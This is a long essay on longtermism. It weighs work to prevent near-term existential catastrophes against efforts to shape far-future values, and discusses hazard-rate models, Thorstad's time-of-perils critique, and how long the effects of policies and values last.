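# Averting present-day dangers to the long-term future versus steering the distant future directly

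## The claim and the terms it uses

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future, usually meaning everything more than about a century from now, is a key moral priority. People who accept this view disagree about how to act on it. Many work on preventing disasters that could strike within decades and permanently destroy humanity's prospects, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. Others want to influence the values and institutions that people will live by long after that. One argument for concentrating on disasters is that people alive today can often tell whether they are reducing a present danger but have little means of telling whether they are improving the distant future.

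Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two projects. One is a treaty in which states agree to stop work on a class of dangerous pathogens, and its backers expect it to lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade. The other is a campaign to improve the values that people will hold in the year 3000. The foundation's staff could find out which states have signed the treaty, which laboratories inspectors have visited, and whether anyone has caught a signatory cheating. They could not prove that the treaty had prevented a catastrophe, since a decade without one might have been luck, but they would know what it was supposed to prevent and how. For the campaign, they could count the people who came to the lectures and perhaps see whether their answers to a questionnaire had changed. But the campaign's intended result is nearly a thousand years away, and nobody can list the events that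 will happen in between.

The campaign might still be the better use of money, and the terms longtermists use help explain how. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) defend strong longtermism, the claim that in many situations the effect on the long-term future is the most important feature of what people do today. Their argument relies on a very large future and on the principle that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens. They think someone who could save either one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a hundred years should save the two.

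They measure the size of the future by expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and ten billion people live in each century, the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion.

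Extinction would mean that none of those people ever lived, and a large enough asteroid could cause it. Existential catastrophe is a wider category. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and any permanent and drastic loss of its potential. A collapse of civilisation that people survived but never recovered from would therefore also be an existential catastrophe.

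A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs. An example comes from Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a doctoral dissertation in philosophy: teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might leave a small, persistent mark on social norms and political systems. Beckstead himself used the phrase more broadly, so that preventing an existential catastrophe was an extreme case of a trajectory change. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, keeps the two apart with a formula. It compares a project *x* with a baseline *b* in which someone simply wastes the money:

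$$\text{gain} = (P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

Here *P* is the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if it does, and a future after a catastrophe counts as zero. The left-hand term is the gain from making survival likelier, and the right-hand term is the gain from making a surviving future better. In an invented example, the baseline chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% and the value of a surviving future is 100. If the treaty raises the chance to 90.9% and changes nothing else, it gains 0.9. If the campaign leaves the chance at 90% and raises the value of a surviving future to 101, it also gains 0.9. Anyone who believed both sets of figures should be indifferent between the projects. Both sets are hard to believe, but biologists, inspectors and diplomats can at least use evidence to argue about the 90.9%, whereas it is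 hard to say who could be an authority on the 101.

### What makes a project legible

This report uses "legible" to describe what the treaty has and the campaign lacks. A project is legible to the extent that other people can check four things about it, using evidence available now or soon. First, it has an identifiable target, meaning a particular danger or condition it is supposed to change. Second, it works by a known mechanism, so others can trace the steps from the money to the result. Third, its direction of benefit is known, meaning that success would make things better. Fourth, it gives early signs of progress, well before the final outcome is known.

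Asteroid deflection does well on all four tests. Astronomers know what kind of object they are looking for, engineers can describe how to push one off course, hardly anyone wants the impact, and progress can be measured by whether the catalogue of large near-Earth objects grows. The year-3000 campaign does badly on all four, though narrowing it would help a little. Most real projects fall somewhere between, and a project can pass one test and fail another.

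A problem's legibility is separate from its importance. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives an illustrative case in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future is on average only 10% as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk of not surviving would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future (20 percentage points of probability times a tenth). Making every surviving future as good as possible would instead add 72%, or 36 times as much. Someone could accept these numbers and still not know which project would raise the 10%.

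Nor does it mean tractable, in the sense that extra effort would achieve much. Bostrom pointed out in *Existential Risks* (2002) that strategic bargaining might keep some irresponsible states out of a treaty, even if everybody would be better off inside it. Such a treaty has a clear target and mechanism, and the foundation's staff could tell if it failed. The opposite also occurs. The life of Jesus had enormous and persistent effects that, as Beckstead remarks, nobody could have predicted.

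An effort to avert a present-day danger can still be very unlikely to make a difference. Greaves and colleagues use an estimate by Matheny that a $20 billion deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike this century, from one in a million to one in two million. The chance that the system prevents extinction is therefore only one in two million, and the project is worth considering only because so many future lives are at stake. If the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, the system saves 50 million lives in expectation, at a cost of $400 each.

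The word "legible" is already used differently in writing on AI safety. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* applies it to problems that company leaders and policymakers can readily understand, and argues that solving those problems can have low or even negative expected value. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a danger they understand remains unsolved, so solving it may only bring the release forward while more obscure dangers remain. This argument is about what decision-makers notice, whereas the four tests are about what outsiders can check about a project. It is still a good reason not to treat "legible" as a term of praise.

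### From maxipok to the 2025 debate

The idea that human extinction would be uniquely bad goes back at least to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.

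In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom turned the thought into a rule for choosing what to work on, which he called maxipok. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb and said there are other moral aims. A year later, in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he argued that utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk should make minimising existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

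His 2013 paper restated maxipok and supplied more arithmetic. If a billion people could live on Earth sustainably for a billion years, there is room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people. (Later writers have attacked maxipok for what it leaves out, an objection that belongs with the choice of projects.)

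Beckstead's dissertation, from the same year, accepted the importance of the far future but widened the goal beyond survival. He argued that what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for the general trajectory of humanity's descendants over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. A 1% existential risk lowers the expected value of the future by 1%, and a lasting change in values could raise or lower it by a similar fraction without causing extinction. Bostrom's arithmetic therefore supports caring about trajectories in general, of which survival is one feature.

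However, Beckstead proposed different methods for the two. He called reducing existential risk potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future, partly because "it works even if we know very little" about what that future will be like. He thought people could reasonably study in detail which existential risks are largest and how to reduce them. He thought making specific guesses about smaller trajectory changes would be less effective. Even at the framing of the US Constitution, which was plainly going to matter for a long time, someone who wanted to do good would have been unsure which clauses to press for. He suggested working indirectly, through better education, science and political systems, and accepting that the good effects would be small and unpredictable.

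The question came up again in March 2025 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. For a week, users marked on a scale how much they agreed or disagreed that, "on the margin", work to make "our extinction" less likely does more good than work to improve the futures in which we survive. Toby Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, the post that set up the event, explained that "on the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no prior preference. He justified the event by saying that many people had stopped talking about longtermism and spoke only of extinction risk, so projects for making the future better had dropped out of the conversation.

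In the debate statement, "our" referred to all Earth-originating intelligent life, so a world in which AI systems killed every human and then built a flourishing civilisation would not count as extinction. A contributor to the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* page noted that on this definition most AI safety work falls under improving futures, which is very different from how people had usually presented it. Several participants in the *Discussion Thread* objected, for much the same reason, that the statement set up a false choice. Others accepted the choice and gave a split answer. One wrote that raising the value of good futures was "probably higher importance, but much less tractable". Another was uneasy about shaping the future in any way beyond making sure it exists, because visions that would have seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad now.

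The closest recent statement of the whole position is David Manheim's post *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (Davidmanheim, 2025), which appeared that week, on 19 March. Manheim argued that the most plausible existential risks are well known and that there are at least some ways to reduce them, if only by not causing them. Some have clear leverage points, such as biosecurity and AI safety. By contrast, he argued, the possible futures after survival are unbounded and nobody has mapped them, and the systems involved become harder to influence as they grow more complex.

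Manheim thought it plausible that most attempts to improve the far future would do good in some plausible futures and harm in others, with no way to know the relative probabilities. He saw "no singular control knob" for future value and very little evidence about what works to guide a civilisation, except for avoiding extinction. He granted that work on better futures is the more neglected of the two. He argued in terms of tractability, but most of his reasons are about knowledge and correspond to the tests for legibility. The lack of a single control knob is a problem of target and mechanism, and the chance that the same attempt could do good or harm is a problem of direction.

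### The argument in steps

No single text sets out the full argument, and those who defend one part of it do not always accept the rest. The version below combines parts from several works.

1. People alive now can end the long-term future.
2. The effect of ending it, or of preventing its end, lasts.
3. Most other effects of present actions on the far future either fade or are impossible to predict.
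4. People can tell that preventing the end is good.
5. Present dangers offer identifiable points at which to act.
6. Therefore longtermists should favour averting present dangers over trying to steer the distant future directly.

Persson and Savulescu (2024) support premise 1 in *On the prospects of longtermism*, arguing that it is much easier to disrupt a well-functioning system than to keep it working. Greaves and colleagues defend premise 2 with the analogy of a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about on the turf but stays put once it drops into a hole. They call a condition like being in the hole a persistent state. Extinction is a persistent state, and survival is too, to a lesser degree.

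Premise 3 combines two separate claims. The first is that effects wash out, meaning their expected size shrinks over time. The second, which Manheim stresses, is that an effect may last and still be impossible to foresee. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats washing out as a serious argument for maxipok, but replies that values and institutions might become locked in during this century, so that later generations could hardly change them.

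For premise 4, Greaves and colleagues claim only that humanity's survival over the next thousand years and beyond is "plausibly" better than its extinction in the near future. A voter in the forum debate similarly argued that most moral frameworks, even if not all, recommend reducing extinction risk, and said they had seen no other plan for the future with such wide support. Premise 5 is Manheim's point about leverage. Bostrom gave examples as early as 2002, when he proposed more money for tracking asteroids, stockpiles of antidotes, rehearsals of emergency quarantine, and a public watchdog to review hazardous physics experiments in advance.

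The conclusion is close to the advice in *Longtermism*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. According to *Longtermism*, the view does not by itself settle how best to help the future, but its main implication is that addressing extinction risks now becomes more important.

Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 would be enough to show that averting catastrophe is worth doing, but the argument needs premise 3 to show that it beats steering the distant future directly. The conclusion is weaker than maxipok. It concerns where longtermists should put their next effort given what they can find out, and it allows for a trajectory project that turns out to have a clear target and a checkable mechanism.

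## Ending a future takes one failure, keeping it takes many successes

To exist in a thousand years, humanity has to get through every century in between. The hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe in a given period, provided that none has happened before it. If *h*<sub>1</sub> is the hazard this century, *h*<sub>2</sub> the hazard next century and so on, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is a product:

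$$S_n = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

People alive now have some control over the first factor. If they make it zero, the whole product is zero, however careful later generations would have been. At best they can make it one, which leaves the other factors unchanged, and those depend mostly on people not yet born.

Suppose the hazard is 10% in each of the next ten centuries. The chance of surviving all ten is then 34.9%. If people removed this century's hazard, the chance would rise to 38.7%, and if they caused a catastrophe, it would fall to zero. Now suppose the hazard is 10% this century but only 0.1% in each of the other nine. The chance of survival starts at 89.2%, and removing this century's hazard raises it to 99.1%. Over a hundred centuries, removing this century's hazard adds about three chances in a million if the hazard stays at 10%, but nine percentage points if later hazards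 are 0.1%.

The arithmetic supports premise 1, that people alive now can end the long-term future, but only for catastrophes that are final, and many would not be. Matthew Rendall notes in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024) that a thermonuclear war might kill most people but probably not everybody. Humanity might then continue for a very long time, so the first factor would be small but not zero.

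### Power to destroy and power to protect

Our power to destroy the future shows how much is at stake, but it doesn't mean that we can secure that future. Someone who can burn down a library can't necessarily make it last a thousand years. So this power alone doesn't show that protecting the future is the best thing anyone can do, because a protector still has to find something that works.

Even within one century, protecting humanity's future is harder than ending it, because protection means blocking every serious route to catastrophe, any one of which would be enough. If there are five independent dangers, each with a 2% chance of ending humanity this century, the chance of surviving all five is 90.4%. A project that eliminated one of them would raise it to 92.2%. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) applies the same multiplication to civilisations in general. If we know nothing about the fraction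 of civilisations that survive each threat, and treat every fraction as equally likely, the chance of surviving *N* threats is one in 2<sup>*N*</sup>. For ten threats that is about one in a thousand. This figure is based on ignorance and isn't a forecast, but it shows how quickly the odds of survival fall as the number of threats grows.

Destroying the future may also take less cooperation than protecting it. A single laboratory could release a dangerous pathogen, while the pathogen treaty from the first section works only if every state with such laboratories joins and complies.

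Ignoring other dangers can badly distort an estimate of what a project is worth. In a much-cited 2017 paper, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie imagined spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years, and their most favourable estimate was 12.5 cents per year of life saved. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad kept those figures but added a total risk of 20% per century from all sources. The cost rose to $50, because humanity would probably die out from another cause long before the million years were up. It rose to $250 when he also assumed that the money would reduce biological risk only in this century. For comparison, he estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life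 for about $100.

Thorstad finds a similar problem in Bostrom's calculation that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. The calculation works only if the cut applies to the total risk over the next billion years. Even a one-in-100-million chance of humanity lasting that long would require an average hazard below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists think the hazard this century is 15% or 20%. A cut that looks tiny as a change in total risk can therefore require later generations to be about a hundred thousand times safer than people today.

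### Why the size of the risk cancels out

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord to assess the value of making this century safer. The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value *v*, that every century has the same risk *r*, and that every catastrophe causes extinction, after which nothing of value happens.

Let *V* be the expected value of the future. With probability 1 − *r* humanity survives this century, which adds *v*, and then faces exactly the same prospects again. So *V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*), which gives

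$$V = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four times as much as one century, but if the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999 times as much.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* + *V*, which equals *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

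$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

and the level of risk has dropped out. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk. This surprises people. A reader of Harris (2023), in *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, asked whether going from 20% to 10% should not have ten times the impact of going from 2% to 1%. It does add ten times as many percentage points of survival. But in the riskier world the reward for surviving is five centuries, and in the safer world it is fifty.

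Even eliminating the present risk would be worth only one century. That is still a great deal, since a century contains billions of lives. Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk could be justified by its benefits to people alive today, but he disputes the claim that such work is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty. An action that lowers the risk by one trillionth gains a trillionth of a century, and he thinks lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

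In the model, causing extinction now would lose all of *V*, while perfect protection this century would gain *v*. The loss is four times the largest possible gain at 20% risk and 999 times at 0.1%, because extinction destroys more value when the future would otherwise be safer.

Thorstad tries several changes to see whether the result still holds. In the first, a project lowers risk in every future century. Permanently cutting a 20% risk per century by a tenth adds only five ninths of a century's value to the future. A commenter on Harris's summary calculated that permanently halving the risk raises the future's value from four centuries' worth to nine.

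Growth helps more, but mainly if the risk is already low. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries at a risk of 20% and 49,950 at a risk of 0.2%. So prevention is less valuable in these models if we are pessimistic about risk, even though pessimism sounds like a reason to work on it.

One objection is that value might jump instead of growing slowly. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a 2022 forum post presenting an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, suggested that a civilisation using even a modest share of the Sun's energy could be worth a billion times as much per century as ours. If that happened soon, prevention would be hugely valuable even under a permanent 20% risk, since a few such centuries would be enough. Thorstad answers in the paper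 that very rapid growth has to begin soon to make much difference, and he doubts that it will. For anyone who shares that doubt, the value of prevention depends on whether humanity is likely to last, and so on whether the risk will fall.

### The time of perils

The hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through this period is known as the time of perils, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad models it with a perilous period of *N* centuries at risk *r*, followed by a lower risk *r*<sub>*l*</sub> for ever. The value of a future that has reached safety is then *V*<sub>safe</sub> = *v*(1 − *r*<sub>*l*</sub>)/*r*<sub>*l*</sub>, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains

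$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}V_{\text{safe}}$$

The left-hand term covers the perilous centuries and cannot exceed *v*. The right-hand term, the only one that can be astronomically large, multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century (*fr*) by the chance of surviving the rest of the perilous period and by the value of the safe future that follows. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in a 20% risk, in multiples of the value of one century.

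| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

For averting present dangers to be worth much to the long-term future, the perilous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% daily chance of dying, one for this weekend only and the other for a year. The first has every reason to spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die within the year even after surviving the weekend, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

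People who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Later technology will be more powerful, so Thorstad thinks the same reasoning implies that the risk will rise unless something prevents it. He examines three things that might.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord treats humanity as a young agent that has yet to acquire virtues such as patience and unity, and Thorstad asks how much any of these could reduce the risk. If a government is now responsible for 5% of the world's people, uniting the world would give it twenty times as many people to protect. It might then take extinction twenty times as seriously, which is well short of the change the hypothesis needs. A more patient government could do more, but voters would probably reject one that was much more patient than they were. The calculation about unity seems too pessimistic because it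 leaves out the possibility that a united world would also stop the arms races that create some of the dangers. Still, nobody in this exchange explains how wisdom would cut the risk a hundredfold within a few centuries.

Another argument for the time of perils comes from economics. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a society divides its workers and researchers between producing goods and producing safety. The hazard rises with consumption and falls with safety. As people grow richer, further consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they move resources into safety. Under some conditions, the hazard rises for a time and then falls exponentially towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he objects that the dangers pessimists mostly fear, engineered pandemics and AI, grow with technology more than with consumption. He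 also objects that the hazard falls only if societies divide their resources well, and each country would prefer to let others pay for the world's safety.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that safety technology can itself be dangerous. Engineers who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and he says leading pessimists oppose deflection research for that reason. The first section used asteroid deflection as its model of a legible project, yet even there it is less certain than it looks that the work would help rather than harm.

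Carl Shulman is more hopeful about protective technology. In a 2022 comment, which the EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry reproduces, he argued that risk would quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survived. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation could stop biological attacks. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could feed themselves through the winter that followed, and local production would let supply chains recover after a disruption. He also thought advanced technology could maintain a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

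The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on Harris's summary, added a reason why the race between attack and defence might end. Once people have invented nearly everything that can be invented, they can build defences against all known dangers without worrying that something new will surprise them. A permanent risk of 10% per century would then need a threat with no affordable defence, and Wei Dai put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%. This answers Thorstad's point that more technology means more danger, provided that invention does run out and that humanity survives until it does. Neither Shulman nor Wei Dai shows that defences will arrive before the weapons they are meant to stop. (Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the perils, which some of his critics regard as the main reason to believe in them.)

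The third candidate is space settlement. An asteroid or a supervolcano is very unlikely to ruin two planets at once, so a humanity spread over many worlds would be nearly immune to natural disasters. Thorstad replies that natural disasters are not the main worry. Ord puts the existential risk from them over the next century at one in ten thousand, against one in six for all dangers together. Thorstad also thinks that anyone able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably send it to Mars. Settlements many light years apart might have years of warning, but they are millennia away, and the argument works only if the period of high risk is short.

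In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) replied that some settlements could be safe even if most were vulnerable. Some groups would leave Earth to get away from its civilisation, and might cut off communication for fear of what it could bring. If there were enough settlements, humanity would still have a long future even if only a small minority survived. He also thought distance should favour defenders, since attackers would have to project force across it and would have little reason to do so.

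Commenters on Rendall's post were less sure. One pointed out that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, so settlements within the solar system would not be far away, and they would be much more fragile than Earth. Another argued that more settlements would mean more places where someone could invent a weapon that destroys them all. In *Dark Skies*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney goes further and, according to The Space Review, puts space settlement in the same category of danger as nuclear war. Rendall concedes that expansion might create worse risks than it removes. His argument makes it plausible that space could eventually protect humanity, but does little to show that it would do so soon.

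### How likely the safe future has to be

Thorstad's critics also reply, more generally, that nobody needs to be confident in the time of perils. Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state, and argues that even a 50% chance would make its life expectancy almost as long, on a logarithmic scale, as certainty would. He cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when people are unsure which discount rate is right, the lowest plausible rate dominates in the long run. The same reasoning applies to survival. If later hazards are equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% per century, removing this century's 10% hazard adds about 4.5 percentage points to the chance of surviving a hundred centuries. That is half the gain if 0.1% were certain, because the 10% case contributes almost nothing.

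The British government's Stern Review on climate change assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. At a constant rate, that means a 90% chance of surviving a century and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years. Rendall finds the first figure plausible but not the second. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, recur for as long as the weapons exist, but others may come only once, when people first build some dangerous technology. Rendall would give a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, though he calls this only his subjective judgement.

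Commenters on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* debated how low that chance can reasonably be. One argued that humanity's long history shows that the risk used to be low. If it is high now, it will either stay high or come down again, and the commenter saw no reason to think it much likelier to stay high. Another replied that the risk might also oscillate or wander, and that only a short period of peril would help. The first commenter partly agreed, but still thought it unreasonable to put the chance at one in 100,000 before looking at the evidence. Thorstad noted that for humanity to have a real chance of lasting indefinitely, the risk must keep falling, and quickly.

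The table shows how much the exact probability matters. Suppose the alternative to a constant 20% risk is two centuries of peril followed by a risk of 0.01%. Someone who gives this alternative a 10% chance should value a 10% cut in present risk at about 16 centuries. If they give it a 0.1% chance, the value falls to about a quarter of a century, not far above the tenth of a century in the simple model.

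Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, thinks such discounts hardly matter. He supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is attainable and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill humanity first, which together divide the value of prevention by a hundred. If the future could contain 10<sup>52</sup> people, as one estimate has it, a factor of a hundred makes no practical difference. Thorstad, quoted in Mathers's (2025) thread *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, responds that longtermists keep making such concessions. They give up some orders of magnitude for the time of perils and more for population decline, and he doubts that their case still holds after all the reductions are combined. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post added that the case for prevention originally required only a dangerous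 technology and a large future, but now also requires a technology that can reduce all other risks to almost nothing.

Thorstad has shown that high present risk does not by itself make prevention astronomically valuable. But his conclusion also depends on the time of perils being improbable enough to ignore, which he has not shown and which is hard to justify on so little evidence. Anyone willing to act on a 5% or 10% chance of a very long future still has a strong reason to prevent catastrophe.

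A long future raises the value of steering as much as it raises the value of averting present dangers. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 81%, which makes humanity 1.25% more likely to survive to the end of this century and of each later one. A reform that made all those centuries 1.25% better would be worth exactly as much, whether there were five of them or five million, but it would have to keep working in every one.

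## Which effects last and which fade

A reform that has to keep working in every later century can fail in any of them, because a government may repeal it or people may stop caring about it. Later reformers might have won the same change anyway, in which case the first campaign only brought it forward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill says that an action's effects "wash out" by a certain date if the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to the value of anything after that date. This definition covers all of these cases.

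An effect can wash out in this sense and still be real. Someone who delays a bus by a minute may change which couples meet and which children are born, and in a few centuries the whole population may be different. But nobody could have told in advance whether the new population would fare better or worse, so the delay makes no difference to the expected value of those centuries. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) reject the claim that actual effects fade, but they find it much more plausible that expected effects do. If expected effects fade fast enough, near-term effects will usually determine which action is best. They call this possibility the washing-out hypothesis and accept it for some decisions, but not for a society deciding how to spend its resources.

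Expected effects fade only if something pulls the world back towards where it would have been. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, imagines a society whose moral values rise or fall by one step in each period, with equal probability. A campaign that moves them from +2 to +3 raises their expected level by one step in every later period, even though nobody can predict the actual level. If each generation instead undoes a tenth of the remaining gain, the expected gain falls to about a third of a step after ten generations and one 38,000th of a step after a hundred. It isn't obvious which case fits moral values better, but repeal, changing fashions and rival movements all look like forces that pull values back.

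### Persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill describe how to find actions whose effects will not fade. There must be at least two persistent states, which the world tends to stay in once it enters them, and one must be much better than another. The world must not have settled into any of them yet, but it must have a real chance of doing so in the foreseeable future. People alive now must also be able to change the odds of which one it enters.

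Human extinction would almost certainly be permanent. Greaves and MacAskill call the chance of humanity evolving again "miniscule". If people's lives are on average well worth living, a world with people is much better than one without them. Societies can also make extinction slightly less likely by paying for measures such as asteroid surveys and better health systems.

Survival is a less certain example of a persistent state. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that humanity would last at least another 87,000 years if it faced only natural dangers, and they note that mammal species typically last between half a million and six million years. But neither figure accounts for dangers that people create, so premise 2, that preventing humanity's end has a lasting effect, still depends on later risk being low.

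Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, doubt that faster economic growth is another way to benefit every later generation. Earth can support only so many people, and extra wealth can improve their lives only so much. If total welfare will level off anyway, faster growth only brings the plateau forward. A policy that got humanity there ten years early would gain roughly a decade of better lives, however many million years followed. Faster space settlement may be an exception. The expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year, so starting earlier could raise the plateau.

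Greaves and Tarsney think extinction has a clear mechanism for lock-in, but they see none for improvements in culture or institutions. They also point out that talented people have been trying for thousands of years to influence values and institutions, in hundreds of competing directions, so one more campaign has a lot of company. They remain very uncertain about whether such work is worthwhile for longtermists. (MacAskill thinks advanced AI could supply the missing mechanism.)

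### What a lasting difference requires

Tarsney splits the recipe into four conditions, which makes it easier to see where a project might fail. The table applies them to preventing extinction and to reforming values.

| Condition | Preventing extinction | Reforming values |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: the target state is much better than the alternative | The choice is between a civilisation and none | The choice is usually between two civilisations, one somewhat better |
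| Tractability: people can make the target state likelier | Some measures are known, but their effect is uncertain | Campaigns have changed values before, against many rivals |
| Persistence: the target state lasts | It lasts only if later risk is low | Later generations can reverse it |
| Persistence of the alternative: without the project, the world would have stayed in the worse state | Extinction lasts unless another civilisation appears | A later campaign might win the same reform |

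People easily forget the last condition. If a reform lasts a thousand years but would have happened ten years later anyway, the campaign for it made ten years' difference.

In *How long do policy changes matter*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) measured both kinds of loss for American laws. He collected more than 800 state policies put to referendums since 1900 whose results were within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Policies that barely passed should otherwise be much like policies that barely failed, so any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the vote. After a hundred years, just under 80% of the policies that had passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had failed.

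Winning a close vote therefore raises the chance that the policy is in force by nearly 100 percentage points at first and about 40 points a century later. Roughly 20 of the lost points come from repeal and 40 from later adoption of policies that had failed. On these figures, reformers have more reason to worry that their policy would have passed later anyway than that it will be repealed.

Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect of passing a policy has a half-life of about 50 years. But most of the loss comes in the first few decades, and he thinks that passing a policy adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time it is in force. He says effective altruist organisations usually assume about five years. He found the same pattern across policy topics, and the best explanation he could find was that people stop paying attention to an issue after the vote. A minor law could last a long time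 because people ignore it, but this seems less likely for a reform that powerful people have reason to fight over. Freitas-Groff found less persistence where a referendum had attracted more news coverage. He guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that cultural changes don't last as long as laws.

### Lack of power and lack of knowledge

Tarsney distinguishes two reasons why people might be unable to improve the far future. They might lack control, so even someone who knew the probability of every consequence of every action would find nothing worth doing. Or they might lack knowledge, so good actions exist but nobody can identify them.

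He thinks a lack of knowledge is much more likely to be the problem. Someone who knew all the probabilities could write a book of instructions for the people and institutions with the most influence over the future. The book could include enough new scientific discoveries and surprising but correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. An ordinary person who knew what to write could therefore have an enormous effect.

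People trying to prevent extinction know which outcome they want to avoid, and the difference between survival and extinction lasts a very long time without any special skill on their part. But they don't know which measures would work. The foundation's staff don't know whether a pathogen treaty would hold, or whether it would cover the pathogens that would otherwise kill everyone.

A reformer of values needs to know much more. Tarsney suggests that some features of human institutions may have several stable forms, so a push at the right time could decide which form lasts. If reformers knew which features these were, they could concentrate on them. He also thinks the right combination of ideas, traditions and institutions can make good values last, as such combinations have done for long-lived religions. But reformers would have to find that combination, and the longer they want the reform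 to last, the harder that is.

This makes premise 3 less permanent than it sounds. Research could make steering easier if reforms fade because people don't know which ones would last, but not if they fade because nothing anyone does can last. The difference matters little for a choice made today, and Tarsney's models aren't designed to distinguish the two explanations.

### Fading as a discount rate

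Tarsney models fading with what he calls nullifying events, after which it no longer matters whether the original project succeeded. If a treaty saves humanity from a pandemic but a war destroys humanity 5,000 years later, the world is then as empty as it would have been without the treaty. If the pandemic does kill everyone but another intelligent species later builds a civilisation, the world then has a civilisation, as it would have if the treaty had worked.

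The rate *r* is the expected number of nullifying events of either kind per year. If *r* is constant, the chance that none has happened by year *t* is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. With *r* at 0.01, that chance is 37% after a century and about one in 22,000 after a thousand years. In the equations *r* acts like a discount rate, but it reflects only the chance that the project has stopped making a difference, and the model gives future people's welfare the same weight as anyone else's.

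In the simpler of his two models, the steady-state model, humanity never leaves the solar system and every year of civilisation has the same value. The expected value of a longtermist project *L* is

$$EV(L) = p\,v_e\int_0^{t_f} e^{-rt}\,dt \approx \frac{p\,v_e}{r}$$

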